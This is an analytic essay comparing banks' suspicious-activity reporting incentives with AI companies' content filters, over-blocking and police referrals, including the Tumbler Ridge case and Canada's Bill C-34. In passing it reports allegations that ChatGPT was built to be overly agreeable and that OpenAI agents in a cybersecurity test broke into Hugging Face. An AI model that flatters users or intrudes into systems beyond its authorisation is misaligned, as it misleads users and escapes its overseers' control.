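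Recent years don't fit a simple link between fines and reports. According to *What 2025's AML Enforcement Data Actually Reveals About Where Screening Fails*, a blog post from a compliance software company, no bank had faced a major US penalty for money-laundering or sanctions failures in 2025 by the time of writing. SARs still reached a record that year. Banks may still have expected fines because of penalties in earlier years. School of Banking reports that filings in Italy rose 11.5% in 2025 to 162,059. The Italian authority attributed the rise mainly to fraud, cybercrime and new online firms that had to start reporting.

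*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that banks under pressure to make profits loosen their reporting policies, which attracts criminal customers and leaves the banks with more suspicious activity to report. The study found more SARs in US counties where banks faced more competition, made less profit or were short of capital. If this is right, a high number of SARs can mean that banks are too lax, which is the opposite of Takáts's diagnosis. A regulator who looked only at the total couldn't tell which problem a bank had.

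### What inspections did to Italian banks

A better test would put pressure on only some banks, then look at both the number and the quality of their reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) came close to this with records from 2012 and 2013. Of the 736 banks in the data, 325 had an on-site inspection in those two years.

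In the raw figures, inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports per quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards. But other things were changing at the same time, and the inspectors didn't choose banks at random, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, and subtracted the change over the same period at uninspected banks. They gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type of business and past reporting.

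With these corrections, an inspection led to about 3.6 extra reports per quarter, or 18% of the average for all banks, so most of the raw increase had other causes. That average doesn't describe a typical bank, because the median bank filed only 2 reports per quarter while the major banks averaged about 345. Larger banks reacted more strongly to inspections.

The researchers then split the reports by quality. Italy's financial intelligence unit, the authority that receives them, rates the risk in each report from 0 to 5 using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. Banks also rate the risk when they file.

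| Reports | Extra reports per quarter after an inspection | Increase over the average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 | 18% |
| Low risk, according to the authority | 1.6 | 16% |
| High risk, according to the authority | 1.7 | 17% |
| Low risk, according to the bank | 0.5 | 7% |
| High risk, according to the bank | 2.2 | 17% |

The last two rows come from a slightly smaller sample. The share of reports that the authority rated as high-risk rose by an estimated 3 percentage points or so, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than 2 or 3 points unlikely. That share should have fallen if the banks had only become more nervous and started reporting weaker cases, so the extra reports were about as good as the old ones.

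The banks' own ratings are less reassuring. Even before an inspection, banks rated more of their reports high-risk than the authority did. Afterward, the share they rated high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, while the authority's ratings barely changed. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have worked harder and believed they were finding riskier cases, or may have wanted to give that impression.

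Most of the effect came from the 192 inspections that ended in disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine. An inspection with no consequences added about 1 report per quarter, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and disciplinary action added about 4 more. This makes sense, because a bank that passes its inspection has no reason to change.

The four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections and houses the financial intelligence unit, so they were evaluating their own employer's work. A rating is also only an opinion about a report. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) partly addressed this second problem by using data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase included reports that were useful to investigators, and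 some evidence suggested that banks had become better at screening as well as more willing to file.

This counts against the view that pressure on banks always produces worse reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure helps until the fine passes F∗∗. Italian banks in 2012 may have been well below that point. Some were probably reporting too little, since another Italian study, cited by Jensen and colleagues, points to "substantial under-reporting" of high-risk cases by selected banks. The inspection study couldn't separate the effect of letters from that of large fines, so it can't show what happens when penalties become extreme. Later research on Italy, after a change in the rules, concluded that bankers there probably do cry wolf.

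### Do more reports lead to more convictions?

Even good reports are worth their cost only if someone uses them. Jensen and colleagues compared the number of reports in EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with money-laundering convictions up to five years later. For every 100,000 people, countries averaged 231 reports and about one conviction a year. Reports seem to help, because countries with twice as many had up to about 40% more convictions. The link remains when the researchers compare each country only with itself over time.

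Once the researchers also allowed for trends that all the countries shared, they could no longer distinguish the link between reports and convictions from zero. Both rose across Europe in these years, perhaps because of new EU rules or international pressure. Extra reports may still be useful, since the common rise may itself be partly due to better use of reports, and conviction figures were missing for more than 40% of the country-years. But a growing number of reports isn't evidence that a country's system works. Similarly, the Netherlands at one time got more convictions than the United States from fewer reports.

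In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) tested whether much tougher US enforcement from 2012 affected local crime. They compared counties with heavy drug trafficking, where laundering is more likely, with other counties and found no evidence of an effect. This was a side check in a study of bank lending, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The main finding is that a bank can leave the business, a possibility the crying-wolf model leaves out. Compliance cost small banks about 0.83% of their assets and large banks 0.08%. In the drug-trafficking counties, small banks cut back and large ones took their place. Total lending held up and small businesses did somewhat better, so the change wasn't obviously bad for customers. But small banks may give up the business in response to a fine that would make a large bank monitor carefully.

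### Blocks have a price, and silent reports mostly don't

In Takáts's model, a bank reports a transaction when the probability of laundering is higher than the cost of a report divided by the expected fine for not reporting. This is the earlier cost formula for setting a threshold, except that the bank counts only its own costs. Like the bank, an AI company sees a private signal, the guardrail's score, and has to decide what to do about it. Whether the company will over-flag depends on how much a mistaken flag costs it, which depends on what the flag does.

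A mistaken block loses the company some goodwill and perhaps a customer. This loss acts like Takáts's reporting fee but requires no law. It may partly explain why Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, but there are no public figures on how many customers the company lost, so the complaints may have mattered more than the lost revenue.

The fee a company pays for over-blocking, in lost business, is often the wrong size. It can be too low, since losing a student on a free plan costs the company almost nothing, even if the block ruined the student's week. It can also be too high for public safety. Gao and colleagues' account of banking may be the better guide here, because a company under pressure for revenue could loosen its filters to win customers and attract the people other companies refuse. For dangerous requests, competition could lead companies to block too little while fear of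 lawsuits leads them to block too much, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance.

Mistaken blocks also don't dilute the value of correct ones. A guardrail that wrongly refuses 1,000 chemists stops the next poisoner just as well as before. Crying wolf causes dilution only when an audience stops listening. Takáts gives the example of product warnings. Companies that fear lawsuits add so many that customers sign without reading them. Users would likewise stop reading a chatbot's safety warnings if it added one to every answer about medicine.

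Silent flags and reports to the police are much closer to the bank's situation, because the user doesn't know about them and so can't complain or leave. Suppose a company expects each missed threat of violence to cost it $100,000, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If a police referral takes $50 of staff time, the company saves money on average by referring anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a real threat. If software can write the referral for $1, that threshold drops to 1 in 100,000. For cases near the lower threshold, the police would have to read about 100,000 referrals to find one real threat.

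OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter are far fewer than that, but they were voluntary. A law that penalized companies for failing to report, but not for mistaken referrals, would give AI companies the incentives banks have had since the 1990s, and AI companies have software that makes reports far easier to write. The harm might also be easier to trace, because investigators are likely to look through an attacker's chat history after a killing, whereas most laundering is never discovered. If a company is almost certain to be caught when it fails to report, even a moderate fine will be a strong incentive, and a very large one is more likely to produce a flood of referrals.

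The company could send the guardrail's score with each referral, so that the police can start with the most serious. That would relax Takáts's assumption that a report carries no detail. Italian banks already send risk ratings with their reports, but after an inspection the banks' ratings rose while the authority's own ratings hardly changed. A company that fears blame for underrating a threat will probably inflate its scores too. The police would have to check the scores against what they later learn about each case, and tell the company when its scores are wrong.

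A fee for reporting a possible murderer would be hard to defend in public. A regulator could instead discourage careless referrals by reviewing a random sample of them each year, along with a sample of flagged accounts the company decided not to refer, and disciplining the company for bad decisions of either kind. The Italian results give some reason to think that inspections with consequences can improve reporting, but those inspectors were looking for banks that had failed to report. Whether the same approach would reduce the number of weak reports is untested.

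## What do regulators and courts punish, and how does that move thresholds?

US authorities punish banks for flagging too little, and they seem never to have fined one for flagging too much. But the largest fines went to firms that knowingly left whole types of payment unmonitored for years, which is much worse than setting a threshold slightly too high. The lawsuits against AI companies also mostly allege too little protection, but it is much harder to tell whether these suits have changed how readily any filter blocks.

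### What an examiner can criticise

Federal examiners generally inspect a bank's anti-money-laundering programme every 12 to 18 months, as part of a wider check on the bank's health. According to GAO, they follow a minimum set of steps from the FFIEC manual and add more where the bank's business is riskier. They at least check whether the bank has suitable controls for finding suspicious activity and reporting it in enough detail. They may raise problems in conversation or in their written report. If the bank is slow to respond, the agency can ask its managers to commit to a remedy, or take formal action such as a fine. The agency must by law issue a cease-and-desist order if the bank has no proper programme or has not corrected a problem the agency already reported to it.

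In fiscal years 2015 to 2018, the agencies found violations at about 23% of their banks each year. Most of the common violations were technical, such as a late cash report or an incomplete SAR. Examiners cited failings in the programme itself in only about 1.4% of examinations. The agencies took formal action 123 times in the four years, or fewer than once per 100 examinations. If every examination carried the same risk, a bank would have less than a 10% chance of facing formal action in ten examinations. A bank with serious faults runs a much higher risk, but most compliance officers will mainly hear small criticisms of their paperwork from examiners.

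A missed report is easy to criticise in hindsight. Suppose an analyst closes 1,000 alerts, each with a 1% chance of involving laundering. About ten of those customers will be launderers. If the police arrest one, an examiner can open the file and find the warning sign that triggered the alert. If the analyst had reported all 1,000, the 990 or so innocent customers would not have known, and nobody would have complained.

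Industry associations told GAO that banks may report sums below the $5,000 legal minimum partly because doing so carries no risk. Banks filed over 44,000 such reports in 2018, about 5% of their total. Not all were filed just to protect the bank, since small sums can matter in terrorism or human trafficking cases.

The same lopsided risk leads banks to write more. About 28% of banks' SARs in 2018 may have involved customers splitting up cash, a familiar pattern that takes little explaining, and most of the associations wanted reports on it to be shorter. Officials at three of four law enforcement agencies agreed that these reports might need less detail. An official at the fourth wanted as much as possible, because the report might be the only intelligence available. A bank can't know which agency will read its report, so it is safest to write for the most demanding one. Analysts also have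 to justify closing an alert in writing, and the more they have to write, the less extra work it is to file a report instead.

### TD Bank kept its alerts down to save money

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as true, the bank's software did not monitor 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion. The bank had left out most cheques, transfers between its own accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bills.

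Many of these payments were harmless, and a bank can have good reasons to exclude some. But TD had not systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008. When a regulator found the gap, the bank said it had always rated clearing-house payments as low-risk but couldn't find any record of that analysis, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024).

TD expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose about 26%. Alerts take up analysts' time, so limiting spending also limited alerts. When staff reviewed the rules for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts.

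| Proposed change | Expected effect on alerts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove countries that were no longer high-risk | None, or fewer | Allowed |
| Add all the missing high-risk countries to the cash-machine rules | Up more than 250% a month | Put off while the bank changed systems |
| Add Zelle payments to existing terrorist-financing rules | Too many, in the bank's view | Dropped; a separate rule followed in 2023 |

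Zelle is a person-to-person payment service, and TD's customers moved over $75 billion through it between 2017 and 2023. From 2020 the bank screened these payments with two rules built for wire transfers, which flagged at least $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out within five business days. Zelle's own limit was $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer would have had to use nearly a month's allowance in a week to trigger an alert. Staff asked for a suitable rule, but a manager called new rules "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

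Yet TD also had too many alerts. It had a backlog of more than 70,000 in 2018, and a consultant found the next year that outdated settings were producing too many for staff to concentrate on risky customers. The bank was over-flagging some payments while ignoring most others. Raising the thresholds on its worst rules might have freed analysts to look at the payments it ignored, but TD had no good way of knowing which rules those were. At first it tuned its rules mainly to reduce false alerts, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

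TD knew that a bank that stopped testing below its thresholds could be punished. After the U.S. Bank case of February 2018, a senior compliance executive told an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below each of its thresholds, but TD had effectively stopped doing so by then.

Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who tried many banks and found TD by far the most permissive. On one day in July 2020, he made cash transactions of $372,000 and $290,000 at two branches. A rule for large cash deposits by businesses might have caught some of his money, but the bank had switched it off in 2011, supposedly for a short time, and left it off until 2022. Branch staff reported their suspicions, but a manager told them to stop sending new referrals about the same customers for six months because an investigation was already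 open.

### Was the penalty big enough to matter?

TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Penalties from two other regulators counted towards these sums, so the total was a little over $3 billion. The bank also had to accept outside monitors for up to four years. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes the department's part of the settlement as its largest penalty under the Bank Secrecy Act.

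A rough calculation shows whether neglecting to monitor transactions could have saved TD money despite the risk of a penalty. The 19 banks surveyed for 2017 spent about $150 on compliance for each alert they reviewed. If TD's unmonitored transactions had raised alerts at the rate estimated earlier, at most one in 800, the bank would have had up to 18 million more alerts, costing up to $2.7 billion. The real saving was probably much smaller, since wages and bills rarely look suspicious and the $150 covers all compliance work. If it was a tenth as large, or $270 million, a $3 billion penalty would on average have outweighed it unless the chance of getting caught was below about 9%. The $37.5 million penalty TD paid in 2013 for missing a Ponzi scheme was far too small to outweigh even that saving.

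The investigation led TD to nearly double its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, but there is less sign that it changed other banks. TD pleaded guilty ten days into FinCEN's 2025 fiscal year. Filings rose only about 2% that year, after growing by more than 4% a year over the previous two. So the biggest penalty on record didn't set off an obvious rush of defensive filing. Other banks may still have lowered their alert thresholds, but nobody tracks those changes nationally.

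### What FinCEN faulted at UBS

In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a US brokerage owned by the Swiss bank UBS, $125 million. The firm had already paid $14.5 million in 2018 for failing to monitor foreign-currency transfers properly, and had told FinCEN that a new system would solve the problem by mid-2019. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the system did not start until March 2021. One reason UBS gave internally for the delay was that the system produced too many alerts while staff were calibrating it.

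Once it was running, the system received only part of the data. In one month that UBS checked, the system missed more than 5% of the transfers and lacked some information about the other party in roughly 12% more. Some transfers dropped out because a payments team had shortened a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". UBS produced monthly reports on the system's performance, but none of them showed a problem, because nobody was responsible for tracing the data back to its source. UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 transfers worth over $10.5 billion.

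A guardrail can fail the same way. If a product update sends scanned documents to the model by a new route that skips the classifier, the company's measured error rates will look as good as before. Sending planted test requests through every route would reveal the gap.

Hindsight also played a part in the UBS case. A coding error had suppressed hundreds of alerts, so UBS reviewed the transfers in 2021 and filed no SARs. FinCEN then criticised how UBS had handled several of the customers, including one in Mexico who was later kidnapped and murdered. But FinCEN did not rely on hindsight alone. In another case, the investigator's main concern was the unknown sender of some transfers. The investigator asked the branch who it was and never got an answer.

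FinCEN also objected that UBS had not told it about the delays. It learned that the monitoring was still failing only through a later investigation. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator fined Sweden's Swedbank $50 million in July 2026 for withholding information, not for its money-laundering controls. U.S. Bank had also hidden its alert caps. A bank that sets a threshold too high but tests it, corrects it and tells its regulator is probably much less likely to be punished than the size of these fines suggests. Regulators have proposed making that clearer by concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures.

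FinCEN warned firms against "papering" over risks, which means writing up a reason for dismissing a warning sign without properly assessing it. The advice is sensible, but a nervous firm could easily respond by writing even more.

### What the cases against AI companies allege

Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice, reinforce delusions and encourage some users to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). These allegations are that ChatGPT intervenes too little, and one obvious response is a stricter filter.

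Other claims in the same suits have less to do with thresholds. The states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer. A filter that judges one answer at a time would do little about this design, because flattery can build up over hundreds of messages that each look harmless. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and not disclosing known risks. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing its filters' error rates, without changing any thresholds.

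The claim about known risks could discourage companies from testing. A company that measures how often its filter misses suicidal users is creating evidence for the next plaintiff, just as U.S. Bank's tests became evidence against it. Courts could reduce this effect by being at least as harsh on a company that never tested as on one that tested and was slow to act.

The suits also go beyond chat. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a complaint about AI agents that hack, and some states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. California's November 2026 suit is mainly about agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made this foreseeable, the Los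 Angeles Times reported. The alleged failure was in controlling OpenAI's own agents, so a stricter filter on users' requests would not have prevented the break-in.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency has not publicly accused either company of intervening too little or too much.

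Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September. People who sue over self-harm or violence are almost by definition complaining that the company did too little to prevent it.

OpenAI says that its protections for young users are industry-leading and that no system can be perfect. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims, so the size of any penalty is a guess. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had earlier agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. According to the Platformer summary, a similar legal approach won $942 million from Meta, so the two figures may cover different cases.

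### Does anyone punish over-blocking?

None of these cases is about a chatbot refusing to answer a harmless question. That isn't surprising, because a chemist who is refused an answer to such a question loses a few minutes, can try another chatbot, and would have trouble proving damages large enough to cover a lawyer's fee.

The law currently adds to the cost of a harmful answer but not to the cost of a refusal, and the earlier cost formula shows how far this can push a threshold. Suppose a lawsuit over one harmful medical answer would cost a company $5 million, and refusing a question would cost it one cent. The company saves money by refusing any question with more than a 1 in 500 million chance of leading to such a lawsuit. If it also had to count the $5 that a good answer is worth to the user, it would refuse only above about 1 in a million. These numbers are invented, and companies routinely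 answer medical questions, so they must expect a refusal to cost them more than a cent.

Banks sometimes turn away customers who are expensive to monitor. At least six of the 11 banks in GAO's 2020 audit said they did not offer accounts to money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money abroad, because of the extra monitoring. One small bank decided against a branch near a college campus, where it would have had to monitor many international students. A separate GAO audit found that some banks had closed money transmitters' accounts partly because these customers attracted more attention from regulators. Most of the customers were presumably honest. An AI company under similar pressure could stop answering questions about medication or self-harm altogether, which would also shut out nurses and worried parents.

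This has met some political resistance in banking. An executive order of August 2025 required US regulators to look for banks that had denied people services because of their politics or religion. The order does more to protect customers whom banks reject out of prejudice than those they reject out of caution.

Consumer protection law might apply to some over-blocking if a company hides it. For example, Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers without notice, and a paying customer could have argued that this was deceptive. Anthropic now labels the switch, so that argument mostly disappears. The law would then have led to disclosure of the blocking but would not have reduced it.

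### Have companies tightened their filters?

The clearest documented change at OpenAI is ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026 with stricter guardrails and parental controls. This was two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did. The private suits and the threat of more may well have influenced the change, but the timing doesn't prove that, and OpenAI may have planned it long before Florida sued. OpenAI applied the stricter guardrails to only one group of users, which should cause fewer mistaken blocks than tightening the filter for everyone.

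The best example at Anthropic is Fable 5, which returned from the government's export ban with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. The company has since reported far fewer blocks, so the pressure did not make its filters permanently stricter.

OpenAI's referrals to the police since the Tumbler Ridge killings might be another sign, but we can't tell from one quarter's figure whether the company had become quicker to refer people.

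Outsiders could test the effect of lawsuits much as the Italian researchers tested inspections. Every month, they would send the same few thousand harmless questions about medicine and mental health to ChatGPT and to chatbots from companies that nobody had sued. If only ChatGPT refused more of them after a suit against OpenAI, the suit would be a likely cause. The test would understate the effect if the other companies also tightened their filters in response to the suit.

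## When should a flagged user be reported to the authorities, and what should the user be told?

A report to the police can prevent harm only if an officer reads it in time or finds it later. Banks' reports are often useful later, when an investigator searches a database for a name. The police have to read a warning about a planned shooting before the attack, so an AI company gains little by sending them more warnings than they can read. Banks must also hide their reports from customers, and AI companies have good reason to hide police referrals from users. AI companies have much less reason to hide why they blocked a request or closed an account.

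### Do investigators use what banks send them?

Nobody knows how often suspicious activity reports (SARs) lead to arrests or convictions, because most agencies don't record it. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Justice to publish yearly statistics. According to GAO, none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them, and the department said the agencies' data systems made it hard to connect a SAR to the outcome of a case. The department's first yearly report also left out two agencies that did track some uses, because it had no procedure for following up on its requests. FinCEN therefore can't give banks a comprehensive account of which SARs helped.

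Most of the automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000 go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of those filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or about 9 million of 167 million. That figure leaves out some use, since nine federal agencies download the data into their own systems. When GAO added records from agencies' systems, it still found that they had opened less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023.

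The 5.4% is the rate for cash reports and doesn't apply to SARs. Banks file cash reports whether or not anything looks wrong, so a low rate is unsurprising. By FinCEN's figures, at least 60% of SARs had been reviewed by the end of 2019, more than ten times the rate for cash reports.

Tax investigators give a much more favourable picture. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that in nearly 80% of IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, the main subject was named in a suspicious activity report (SAR). Agents searched bank filings in 94% of cases, running over 3.9 million searches.

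Both accounts can be right, because one counts the reports that get used and the other counts the investigations that use them. Suppose an agency opens 3,000 investigations a year, and the main subjects of 2,400 of them appear in five SARs each. The agency would find SARs in 80% of its cases but use only 12,000 reports, or 0.25% of the 4.8 million that FinCEN received in fiscal 2025. The number of investigations is invented, and other agencies would use other reports, but a database can be very useful even if most of its reports never help anyone.

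The 80% doesn't show that the reports made a difference, either. People who commit large tax frauds tend to have odd-looking bank accounts, so a bank may well have reported them, and agents might have built the same case without the report. The tax investigators also cite a 98% conviction rate in cases that used bank filings, but that means little without the rate for cases that didn't use them.

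FinCEN could get a better answer by picking a random sample of 1,000 SARs that are five years old, finding out which agencies opened them, and asking what came of each. This would estimate the share of SARs that helped, to within about 3 percentage points, without every agency having to log every search. Banks are starting to get some feedback through a programme that the tax investigators set up in March 2025.

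### What is an unopened report worth?

Police keep many fingerprints that never match a crime scene, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The same goes for bank reports. If *s* is the probability that anyone ever opens a report, *v* is its value when they do, and *c* is its cost, it is worth filing when

*s* × *v* > *c*.

To be worthwhile, a $300 report with a 5% chance of being opened must be worth more than $6,000 on average when someone opens it. That is plausible for a report that reveals a fraudster's hidden account, but much less so for the tenth report on the same corner shop. The calculation should also count the customer's loss of privacy. Otherwise, it would justify keeping a file on everybody, since anyone might commit a crime one day.

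Useless reports are hard to pick out beforehand. The $10,000 limit for cash reports dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. An inflation-adjusted limit would have cut filings by at least 90% a year since 2014. But nearly half the investigations that the tax agents opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report under $20,000. Agents would lose some of these people under the higher limit, though others would still appear in a SAR or a larger cash report.

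Leaving a warning about violence in a database is a poor way to use it. A detective can trace laundered money years later, but a warning can't prevent a shooting if the police first find it afterwards. A stored warning could still help if the police come across the person before then for another reason, such as a neighbour's complaint.

AI companies can offer some of this benefit without sending the police anything in advance, by keeping flagged conversations and answering requests about particular suspects. OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only under valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Governments made 309 requests in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The numbers are growing quickly but are tiny next to the tax agents' 3.9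 million searches. Requiring a separate request for each suspect slows the police down but protects everyone else's conversations.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company's reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Under that standard, a user's description of a shooting can worry every reviewer and still fail to qualify if nothing suggests the shooting will happen soon.

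On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. OpenAI had banned her first account and had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found her second account only after her name became public. A bank would have had a better chance of recognising her, because it checks the identity of anyone who opens an account.

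O'Leary wrote that OpenAI loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't discussed a target, a means or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police.

OpenAI adopted its new criteria "several months" before late February, which is after the ban but apparently before the attack. If the company had applied them to accounts it had recently banned, it might have warned the police in time. O'Leary's letter mentions no such review. Regulators often make banks review old alerts after they correct a threshold, and U.S. Bank filed 2,121 late SARs after doing so. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages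 flagged for safety reasons*).

Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that chief executive Sam Altman was among the leaders who overruled the staff's recommendation to call the police. Outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, The Canadian Press reported in October.

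### How many people would the police have to visit?

The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That may be true, but a standard that required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account would also have required it to report every account that looked equally worrying, and most of those users presumably never hurt anyone.

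The table assumes that police check every such user, that each check takes five hours, and that checking a real attacker prevents the attack half the time. An officer works 1,800 hours a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Similar accounts for each real attacker | Checks per attack prevented | Officers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | about 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | about 6 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | about 560 |

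Preventing a school shooting seems well worth the work of six officers for a year. If it took 560 officers, the police could probably save more lives by using them some other way, and they would have questioned nearly 200,000 people who had planned nothing. The right standard therefore depends heavily on how many accounts looked like this one. OpenAI is in the best position to find out, and the review that Solomon asked for would provide the number.

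The assumption that a check works half the time is just as uncertain. The attack came eight months after the ban. An officer who visited in June might have found and removed a gun, or might have accepted the teenager's explanation and left.

Over-reporting could also cause harm that police hours don't measure. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a visit from the police may stop mentioning them, and then the chatbot can't steer that person towards help. People were angry in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report users who threaten others, according to Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism. Geist, who writes about technology law, argues for more openness about companies' standards rather than more reports to the police. Sharon Polsky, a privacy advocate quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on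 behalf of the state."

These objections count against a very low threshold. They are a weak defense of the June decision if staff did recommend a referral, because trained reviewers who had read the conversations would have picked this account out from many others.

### What Canada's bill would change

Canadian ministers told OpenAI in February to change its practices quickly or face legislation. OpenAI has since changed its rules, but the law is still the same. Bill C-34, which covers social media and large chatbots, was still in committee on December 5, and members will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

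The first-reading text of a Canadian bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and have it write guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The bill's wording is much broader than OpenAI's.

| Who decides | What calls for a report | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning of serious harm | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even with no stated target, means or time | No |
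| Companies under Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm | The guidelines would say when they "should" |
| US banks | Reason to suspect a link to crime | Yes |

Under the bill's test, a company needs only to suspect a risk of harm, and the harm need not be imminent. Read literally, the test could cover a great many angry messages. The threshold in practice would depend on the Commission's guidelines, which don't exist yet. They could narrow the test, and they would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

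Like the US law on child sexual abuse material, the bill wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content. But another clause would require a chatbot to break off the conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. To comply, a company would need software that reads what users write, which would leave it with many flagged conversations to make decisions about.

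Each large chatbot company would also have to publish a safety plan with any criteria it uses for notifying the police and the number of notifications it made. This would be an improvement because outsiders could compare the rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a company would be allowed to leave out commercial or technical information it treats as confidential, and it might claim that its criteria qualify. The plan also wouldn't have to include how many accounts reviewers considered but didn't refer, although later regulations could require this. Without that number, outsiders couldn't judge a figure like OpenAI's 200 or so referrals.

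An Epoch Times opinion piece on the bill warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies a strong incentive to play safe. The same incentive led banks to file defensively. The danger may be smaller while the police guidelines are not binding, since it isn't clear that a company could be fined just for departing from them. But the bill would also let the government prescribe binding measures for dealing with users who threaten violence.

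Some proposals would take the hardest decisions away from companies. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, describes reported talks between Solomon and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Van Dort wants something similar in the United States, but concedes that a duty to report clear threats might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. Experts would face the same uncertainty as OpenAI's staff, but they would have less reason to worry about the company's reputation, and they could see cases from several companies and learn how each turned out.

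### Child-abuse reports show what volume looks like

AI companies already report apparent child sexual exploitation in bulk. US law requires online companies to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that reviews each report and forwards it to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. In the third quarter, it made about two referrals a day to the police over threats of violence.

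An abuse image is illegal in itself, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next, and software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But a reviewer who reads a violent story has to guess whether the writer intends real violence. A company could therefore report every abuse image it finds without reporting every violent conversation.

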